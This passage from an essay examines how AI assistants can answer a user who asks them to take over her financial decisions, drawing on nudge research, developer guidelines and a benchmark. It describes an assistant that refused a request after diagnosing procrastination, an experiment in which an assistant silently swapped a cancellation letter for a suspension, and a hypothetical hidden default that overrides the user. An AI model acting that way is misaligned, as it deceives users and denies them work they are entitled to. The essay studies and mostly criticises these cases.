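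All the tasks were hypothetical, and participants who refused may have distrusted these three advisers rather than AI assistants in general. Even so, the proportions can help a builder choose a default for people who haven't stated a preference. Many of them would rather an assistant didn't act alone, so leaving decisions with them is a reasonable guess at what they want. The figures are no evidence against Lena. Participants were willing to let an adviser act in 62% of the cases, and a person's explanation of why she wants a handover is better evidence of her wishes than an average.

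Willingness to hand over decisions isn't always a good sign. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, a 2022 study of why people trade control for economic security, links this trade to feeling ineffective as a decision-maker. It argues that evidence that people value choice has to be reconciled with equally good evidence that they sometimes don't want it. Someone who hands over her money because she thinks she manages it badly may be wrong, and a boost could help her find out. Lena doesn't doubt her ability, so this explanation doesn't fit her.

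### How much a default changes

Builders who leave decisions with Lena by default are assuming that defaults work, but in 2022 researchers disputed whether nudges work at all. Mertens and colleagues had combined more than 440 measured effects from over 200 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Averages of published studies tend to be too high because journals publish striking results more readily than disappointing ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04.

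They found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information and for those that offer help such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether they have an average effect. For nudges about money, the estimate fell from 0.23 to zero.

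DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, also found a large gap between the effects of nudges in published trials and in government practice. They collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that test such interventions for public bodies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos still describe the smaller effect as sizeable, since it was an 8% increase. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small studies make worse. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found a small average effect, which was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

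These averages are hard to reconcile with the jump in participation that automatic enrolment produced, unless an average is a poor guide to any one nudge, as several critics concluded. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) puts the probability that all the combined nudges have the same effect at zero, so the average is at best the middle of a wide range. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, examined some of the individual studies and argued that the average is meaningless with or without the correction. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in every area except money, where they had only 35 effects to analyse. Some nudges may therefore work well even if the average one doesn't.

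A separate 2023 analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, reports an effect size of 0.58 for defaults alone, based on 14 observations, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. For making an option inconvenient, it reports 0.67, based on only five observations and with an even wider range. The paper warns against reading much into such small groups. If the figures are roughly right, though, a hurdle such as a monthly renewal changes behaviour about as much as a default does. Builders who want to influence Lena after she has made her request can therefore expect a hurdle to work, which is a reason to be wary of it.

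These findings don't transfer neatly to a default that leaves people with decisions to make. Such a default creates work, whereas a pension default saves it, so fewer people may stay with it, unless the reluctance to delegate that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured keeps them there. The studies also measure outcomes, such as having a pension or sending in a form, rather than how people reached them. The savers who stayed with automatic enrolment, for example, may never have made a decision. Similarly, if a builder left Lena's decisions with her by default and reported that 80% of customers stayed with that default, this would show how many kept the decisions, but not whether they made any.

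### Telling people about the default

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that how easily a nudge sways people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. The review found that it doesn't matter whether people have been told about the nudge, or whether they are thinking quickly or carefully. This suggests that builders can be honest about a default without making it less effective.

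A builder who explains the default on the day Lena connects her accounts is therefore unlikely to weaken its effect. But this also means that disclosure protects people less than one might hope. If customers behave the same way with or without the notice, it has probably not prompted many of them to reconsider. Its main value is then that customers are not deceived and those who object know what to change.

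It matters more to the charge of self-defeat that a default's effect depends on what people already want. In the silent version, many customers would rather keep their decisions, so a default that leaves those decisions with them mostly helps them do what they prefer. In the considered version, Lena wants to hand her decisions over, so a mere nudge is unlikely to stop her, as Parmer's argument also implied.

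### When an assistant questions the instruction

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial of Lena's assistant, an experiment with 360 American adults. It studied assistants that let their memory of a user override what the user now asks for, a problem that public complaints had suggested. One person asked for another image prompt, calling it a final attempt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, diagnosed procrastination and refused. In another case, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. That assistant was following a rule the user had set, as Lena's would be if she had asked it in January to make her choose her own charities.

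In the experiment, each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a young company and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The lead investor then pulled out most of its money. All 360 participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned each participant to one. In the first, the assistant complied. In the next three, it questioned the decision, either by quoting the participant's own main reason for investing, by asking for reconsideration without mentioning the past, or by openly resisting. In the fifth, it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first. In the sixth, it quietly wrote a letter that only suspended the investment.

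| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Later said they wanted only to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 88% | 43% |
| Quoted the participant's earlier reason | 47% | 65% |
| Asked for reconsideration | 55% | 57% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 60% |
| Offered its view first | 61% | 57% |
| Swapped the letter | 12% | 70% |

When an assistant questioned the decision, or only asked whether it could comment, the share of people who carried out their instruction fell by roughly 28 to 42 percentage points, even though they only had to repeat the instruction to get the letter at once. Offering a view on request reduced the share about as much as open resistance did. Asking Lena one question takes very little of her time, but it seems that even a polite question can stop many people. Yang concludes that assistants should save such pauses for decisions important enough to justify them.

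It is harder to say whether the questions helped people decide. Among the 60 people whose assistant simply complied, 26 said afterwards that they wanted only to suspend the investment. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation and either no longer wanted it by then or changed their minds soon after. A question might have given people like them a chance to stop. But participants who heard doubts from the assistant may have taken them as a hint about what the experimenter expected. The money was imaginary, the session lasted about sixteen minutes, and the scenario probably determined the choice to withdraw, since every participant made it. Their instructions were closer to Lena's request on the tired evening than to the one she made after a week.

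The assistant showed participants the swapped letter in full, and they could send it, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five of the 60 sent it, though it didn't do what they had asked. Of those, 34 later said they wanted to suspend, and the other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. We can't tell how many of the 34 had noticed the change and agreed with it, because Yang asked only after they had sent the letter. Still, only seven people in this group ended up sending the letter they had asked for. An approval step like the one Wealthsimple built for Penny formally gives customers the final say, but in this experiment most people used it to approve a decision they hadn't made.

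Participants whose letter the assistant had swapped also felt little pressure from it. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 2.6 for questioning their decision and 2.4 for trying to change their minds, about the same as participants whose assistant had complied. Ratings ran from about 4 to 5 in the groups where the assistant openly questioned participants or offered its view, although every letter sent in those groups was the one the participant had asked for.

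Mihale-Wilson's participants resisted fully autonomous action but did not always see it as a loss of autonomy. People normally push back when somebody restricts their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, a 2025 preprint, suggests that an AI system can restrict people so inconspicuously that they never push back. It reports a study of this idea in which 137 people shopped for a T-shirt while a budgeting app interfered to different degrees.

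A builder can't show that a design protects Lena's autonomy by asking whether she feels in control. She might feel in control while approving forty payments she hasn't read, and feel pestered by an assistant that asks one fair question and then does as she says. Counting how often customers change or reject the assistant's proposals would be more informative, as would asking some of them what they want before they see a proposal. If what they approve matches the proposals far better than it matches what they said they wanted, the design leaves them little control beyond pressing the approve button.

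## How an assistant can answer a request to take over

A company can build its answer to Lena into the product, as Wealthsimple did with Penny's confirmation step. But many assistants run on general-purpose models, and such a model's reply to her depends largely on how its developer trained it to respond to people who ask it to decide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish long documents on how their models should behave.

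### What developers want from their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI regards faithfulness as the foundation and takes facilitating human agency to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

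Two of these values conflict in Lena's request. Taking over her money is faithful to what she wants, but it doesn't improve her ability to choose a fund, and a model trained to strengthen that ability might teach her instead. If faithfulness is the foundation, her wishes should presumably come first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old, points out that the five values often conflict and that the document is necessarily about trade-offs.

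In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length the passage closest to Lena's case. OpenAI doesn't want a model that only follows instructions literally, because such a model is no help when the user has overlooked something. It also doesn't want one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's and risks paternalism. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise the likely regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision already made. Builders who trained a model this way couldn't defend steering Lena by claiming that she would agree on reflection.

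The model should also check with people when it expects that they wouldn't endorse their request on reflection. So it would ask Lena a question on her bad evening. After her week of reading, it would have no particular reason to expect her to change her mind.

Most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change, but OpenAI keeps firm limits for cases where people need protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Contextual cues, such as a user's tone, can override some defaults, while others require an explicit instruction (OpenAI, 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*). Lena's considered request is explicit, so it should override either kind. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that it made as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

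The company that builds a product on the model still ranks above the person who uses it, and Mowshowitz finds this order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If a bank tells the model to confirm every payment, the model should follow the bank, whatever Lena has asked for. In 2025 OpenAI justified giving developers this freedom by saying that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition protects Lena only if another firm offers what she wants and she can easily move her money there.

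OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that the update kept this commitment, but it is hard to apply to Lena without first choosing a sense of autonomy. Someone could cite the commitment against the handover if they think autonomy means deciding well, or against refusing her if they think it means having the final say.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Mowshowitz objects instead that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case. An angry email is a fairly easy case, because a short pause is little trouble and many people would be glad of it. The case is much harder if the person has already paused for a week.

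OpenAI has meanwhile begun selling a form of handover through dots, agents that stay on all the time and take on continuing responsibilities. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own. OpenAI also says that it helps to "keep important decisions in your hands", which leaves open whether Lena or the company determines which decisions are important.

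Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting a lesson in how to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives.

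The test of endorsement on reflection works well for Lena because she has reflected on the handover and endorses it. It is less reliable for people who haven't reflected, because the model has to predict what they would conclude.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is draft guidance from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go. Forethought wrote it in a couple of days and calls its conclusions very tentative. The draft describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", which taken alone would rule out Lena's handover. But it also says that the model should help a user who asks for something the model disagrees with, unless this would cause harm, because the decision belongs to the user. Forethought had in mind people who want advice, not people who want to stop deciding,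 so the draft doesn't say which principle should take priority when the user decides to have someone else decide.

Forethought mainly worries that models answer the question they are given when they should ask whether the person is making the decision in the right way. In one of its examples, an executive is about to divide computing power among several teams after hearing them argue for it in a meeting. Ideally, the model suggests that such a large decision deserves a better process. When the executive says there is no time, the model accepts this and gives a recommendation. When the executive then wants help justifying a small allocation to the safety team, the model says it disagrees on one point but still helps.

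To keep the reframing from becoming tiresome, Forethought proposes asking whether the user would thank the model for it, either now or in hindsight. Relying on hindsight is risky because Lena might end up grateful however the assistant had treated her, which is also why her later gladness was poor evidence. The risk is smaller here because the test justifies only a remark that she can ignore. If builders used it to justify a monthly renewal because she would thank them next year, they would again be overriding her based on a prediction.

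### A test that rewards leaving decisions with people

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure whether assistants support people's agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future wilfully by acting in one's environment. The researchers tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated messages for each kind. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and filtered them for quality, and o3 scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

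One of the six behaviours is Defer Important Decisions. In each message, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says that they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently left these decisions to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. A model loses the most points for deciding for the user, and fewer for subtly steering them towards an option.

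| Developer | Average score for deferring important decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

Models from the same developer also differed widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. A typical reply expressed hesitation about deciding, then recommended a course of action anyway. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are more useful for seeing what the test rewards than for choosing an assistant today.

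Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark does mark down an assistant that honours a considered request. A model that simply made the decision would lose points whether the user had thought for a week or a minute, because the list of faults gives no credit for the user's reflection. They assume that people shouldn't rely on present models to make consequential decisions, such as whether to quit a job, in a brief, one-turn exchange. Lena's request is different, because she spent a week on it and the assistant will keep learning about her aims for a year. Her request is also less like the simulated users' requests than it might seem. Their appeals to stress are what one would expect from Lena when she is tired, and a model that declines to decide for her that night may be helping her.

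Another of the six behaviours can call for the opposite response. To see whether models push their own values on people, Sturgeon and colleagues simulated users with very unusual priorities, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, who had to choose between that priority and something conventional like money. A model scored well by going along with the unusual priority. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, and Meta's scored highest, at 56.2%. Lena would rather run a choir than watch her investments closely. An assistant that kept reminding her of the financial benefits of paying attention would be manipulating her values by this test's standard, but one that took the decisions off her hands would lose points on the other test.

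Models lose marks on a third behaviour, Maintain Social Boundaries, if they agree to take the place of a human partner or professional, such as a financial adviser. Some of Anthropic's models from 2024 scored around 90% on it, while Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, scored 12.7%. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that views about which relationships are appropriate may change as models improve. The standard already looks dated in finance, where brokerages offer trading agents to millions of customers.

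These problems don't make the benchmark a bad one for its intended purpose. Its makers call it a diagnostic tool, discourage anyone from treating it as a leaderboard, and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores. They also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies, and found that individuals agreed rather poorly about what supports agency. But a developer who ignored the warning and trained for a high score on important decisions would produce an assistant that turned Lena down, and the company could then cite the score as proof that it respected her agency. A fairer test would present the same decision twice, once with evidence that the person had thought it through and once without, and give credit for treating the two people differently.

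### Six answers to Lena

In the considered version, premise 2 of the charge holds whatever the assistant does, because Lena's request is an exercise of her autonomy. Suppose premise 3 also holds in its narrower form, so that if her autonomy is the only ground for refusing, her considered request settles what her autonomy calls for. The assistant's possible answers then differ in how they bear on premises 1 and 4 and on the four ways steering might defeat itself.

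| Answer to the considered request | Resists her for her autonomy's sake (premise 1) | Gets round her request (premise 4) | Contradictory aim | Less autonomy than if it complied | Disrespects her autonomy | Insults her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | No | No | No | Not applicable | No | No |
| Comply on terms she agrees to | No | No | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Give a reason against, then comply | Hardly | No | No | Unlikely | No | Only if it talks down to her |
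| Ask once | Briefly | Not if the question is plain | No | If she gives up a plan she still wants | Slightly | Possibly, as she has already explained |
| Keep the decisions with her by an undisclosed default | Yes | Yes | If the aim includes her say over who decides | Probably | Yes | Yes, once she finds out |
| Refuse | Yes | No | If the aim includes her say over who decides | Depends where she goes next | Yes | Depends on the reason |

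An assistant that complies avoids the charge of self-defeat because it doesn't resist her request. But it may still leave her worse off. If she forgot to mention loans, it has to guess what to do when her sister asks for one, and if she said nothing about her charities, it has to choose her goals for her. Complying is also the worst answer in the version where she is tired, because the assistant would rearrange her finances over something a letter from the bank prompted her to say.

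Agreeing on terms deals with much of this. The assistant might propose to pay all of Lena's bills, invest within the level of risk she has described, and give to music teaching for children in her town, up to a yearly total. It would ask her about anything outside these limits. It would also suggest reviewing the arrangement after the year she mentioned and tell her how to end it sooner. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for dots, where the user defines what the agent may do alone. Settling the terms first helps Lena get what she asked for.

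She has to be able to change the terms, though. If the assistant fills in a narrow scope and a monthly review in advance and waits for her to press "accept", it is using a default again, and she may take the suggestion as expert advice. If she deletes the monthly review and the assistant keeps it anyway, it has imposed a hurdle. The terms also need to say what happens if she doesn't respond on the review date. If the whole arrangement stopped, her electricity bill could go unpaid just because she was on tour with the choir. It would be better for the assistant to keep paying the bills for a few weeks, make no new investments or gifts, and try to reach her.

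Lena might still be making a mistake, and the assistant may have noticed something she hasn't. Suppose she wrote last year that choosing the Christmas donations with her father was the best afternoon of the winter. The assistant can tell her that handing over the donations would mean giving that up, and then do as she asked. She can still consider the reason and reject it, so the assistant isn't circumventing her request. Forethought recommends handling disagreement in much the same way, by stating a view, giving the reason and moving on. What the assistant says matters as much as how politely it says it. A fact about her own life could give her a good reason to change her mind, while a remark that people ought to manage their own money would only be the builders' opinion.

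When the assistant gives its reason also matters. In Yang's experiment with the cancelled investment, many participants dropped their instruction when the assistant questioned it, even though they only had to repeat it. If the assistant gives its reason and then waits, Lena has to ask twice. If it sets up the handover and mentions the Christmas donations in the same message, she gets what she wanted without doing anything more, and can take back control of the gifts with one sentence. When she can cancel the handover, the assistant has little reason to make her wait for its opinion.

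Asking Lena even once whether she means it makes her wait. An assistant with a real doubt may still ask, but in the version where she has thought the request through and explained it, she might reasonably feel that nobody read her explanation. And if a tired user gives up a good plan because the question made it sound foolish, they end up with less say over their life than if the assistant had complied.

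The most serious case is an undisclosed default. Suppose the assistant replies "All set", but a rule in the software then returns every gift above £20 to Lena for approval, because the builders believe people should choose their own charities. All four premises hold. She has asked carefully, the builders have resisted for the sake of her autonomy, and they have given her nothing to argue with. She can't even leave in protest, because she doesn't know about the rule. The result is probably poor as well, since she will mistake the requests for errors or approve them without reading, and will be choosing her charities only in name. When she discovers the rule, she will also learn that the builders chose to manage her quietly instead of telling her what they thought.

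An undisclosed default might still look successful in a customer survey, as the swapped letter would have in Yang's experiment. But OpenAI's values of honesty and transparency count against using one, as does its warning about privately deciding what people want.

In the silent version the same default is much less objectionable, provided that the builders explain it on the first day.

Refusing is more honest. If the assistant says that it won't choose her charities because her giving ought to be her own, she knows what it won't do and why, though the first three premises still count against the builders. Whether she also ends up with less autonomy depends on what she does next. If she moves to a more careless product that buys whatever its maker is promoting, she will have less say over her life than if the assistant had agreed to choose for her. If she stays and enjoys choosing, she may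 lose little.

Refusing for other reasons is a different matter. The assistant may be bad at judging small charities, and then it should decline, as an honest accountant declines to give legal advice. Its builders may also have it refuse so that charities stay answerable to human donors. Either way, the assistant should give the real reason, because saying "I can't" when it means "I won't" is a small deception.

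### What a question is worth

Builders have to choose one policy for many people before they know which of them have thought about their requests. Sunstein often compares ways of deciding by their decision costs (the time, effort and worry of deciding) and their error costs (the losses from mistakes, allowing for how common and how bad they are). A sensible policy keeps the total low. Approving forty payments a month has high decision costs and saves Lena from few errors. Asking her a question before the handover adds a small decision cost and may prevent one large error.

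In this invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant to take over, and 200 of them haven't thought about it and wouldn't stand by the request. Asking one question ("Do you want me to trade without showing you first?") identifies three quarters of those 200. A mistaken handover does the person 1,000 units of harm, on a scale that also measures the nuisance of the question.

The question catches 150 of the 200 mistakes and saves 150,000 in all, or 150 for each person asked. Even if each person's time and irritation came to 20 or 30, asking would be well worth it.

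After the first question, 850 people have confirmed their request, and 50 of them are still making a mistake, about 5.9% compared with 20% before. If a second question also catches three quarters of the mistakes, it prevents 37.5 of them on average and saves 37,500, or about 44 per person. That is less than a third of what the first question was worth. A third question would be worth about 12 per person.

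In general, if *s* is the share of requests that are ill-considered, *c* the proportion of those that a question catches and *L* the loss from a mistaken handover, then asking is worth *s* × *c* × *L*. After everyone with a considered request has confirmed it, the new share is

*s*′ = *s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*).

With *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.75, this gives 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%.

A second question takes only a minute, but the figure of 44 for its value is almost certainly too high. It assumes that the second question works as well on the remaining 50 people as the first did on the original 200, when the first has already failed with these 50. Some were too tired to read it. Others have a false belief about refunds that the question didn't mention, so repeating it won't correct that belief. If the second question catches only a quarter of the 50, it is worth about 15.

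The loss of 1,000 assumes that a mistaken handover lasts the whole year, but people can also cancel. If the loss builds up evenly and half of the people who handed over by mistake notice and cancel after a month, the average loss falls to about 540. With the other original assumptions unchanged, the first question would then be worth about 81 and the second about 24.

The example has also ignored the people who meant what they asked, and a polite question may put some of them off. Suppose that one in ten people with a considered request gives up each time the assistant asks, and loses something worth 200 to them, such as their evenings. The first question still does much more good than harm. It saves 150,000 and loses 16,000, because 80 of the 800 give up. That leaves 720 considered requests and 50 mistaken ones. If the second question catches a quarter of the 50, it saves 12,500, but another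 72 people give up and lose 14,400. The second question therefore does slightly more harm than good, even without counting the time it takes.

All of these numbers are guesses, and no one seems to know the most important one, the share of requests that are ill-considered. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated don't show this share, but a company could estimate it by asking a sample of customers again a month later.

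The assistant also shouldn't use one percentage for everybody when it has evidence about the person making the request. Lena gave reasons, a plan for the evenings and an estimate of what a poor year would cost. If the chance that she hasn't thought about it is 2%, the first question is worth only 15. If the chance is 60% on the bad evening, the question is worth 450. Suppose the harm from asking is 30 each time, counting her time, her irritation and the risk of putting her off a good plan. The assistant should then ask only when the chance is above 4%, so it would question Lena when she is tired but not when she has considered her request.

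To avoid the charge, the calculation must count a handover as mistaken only if the person wouldn't stand by it. If the builders also count handovers they consider unwise, the calculation will favor questioning Lena because they dislike her plan, and she could confirm her decision ten times without lowering the figure. Under the narrower definition, each confirmation is evidence that she means it, so the case for asking again weakens.

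### When the handover can't be undone

These numbers depend heavily on the ability to cancel. Suppose instead that the handover is irreversible, or that the assistant is about to use Lena's savings to buy an annuity she can't return, and that a mistake would cost her 20,000. Noticing the mistake after a month would not reduce the loss. Under the original assumptions, the first question is worth 3,000 a person and the second about 880. Under the more pessimistic assumptions, in which the second question catches only a quarter of the remaining mistakes and some people give up good plans, that question is still worth about 300. If asking costs 30, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%, so even Lena's 2% justifies a question.

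If the assistant asked a second question in the same minute, she would probably still be tired. Waiting a few days and then asking about something different, such as whether she knows that she can't get the money back if her father needs care, is more likely to reveal a problem that the first question didn't. During the delay, annuity rates can fall, and a person who has already thought her request through has to live with the uncertainty for longer. But unlike a monthly renewal, this delay ends in her decision.

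The assistant should also ask its question about the purchase, not about the handover as a whole. Lena can let it pay bills and trade funds from Monday, and it only has to check with her about the annuity. In March 2026 OpenAI similarly described its guidance on side effects as favouring reversible steps and avoiding unwelcome surprises. The October update let users explicitly override this guidance, which made Mowshowitz sad. So a model that follows the Spec would probably check with Lena before buying the annuity, unless she had told it that it needn't.

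If she has told the assistant not to check with her, the builders face a smaller version of the original problem, because asking her before buying the annuity would go against her instruction. They can reasonably ask her, when she gives the instruction, whether it covers purchases she can't reverse, since people who say "don't check with me" are often thinking of routine payments like the electricity bill. If she says yes and names the annuity, the assistant already has the answer it would have sought before buying it.
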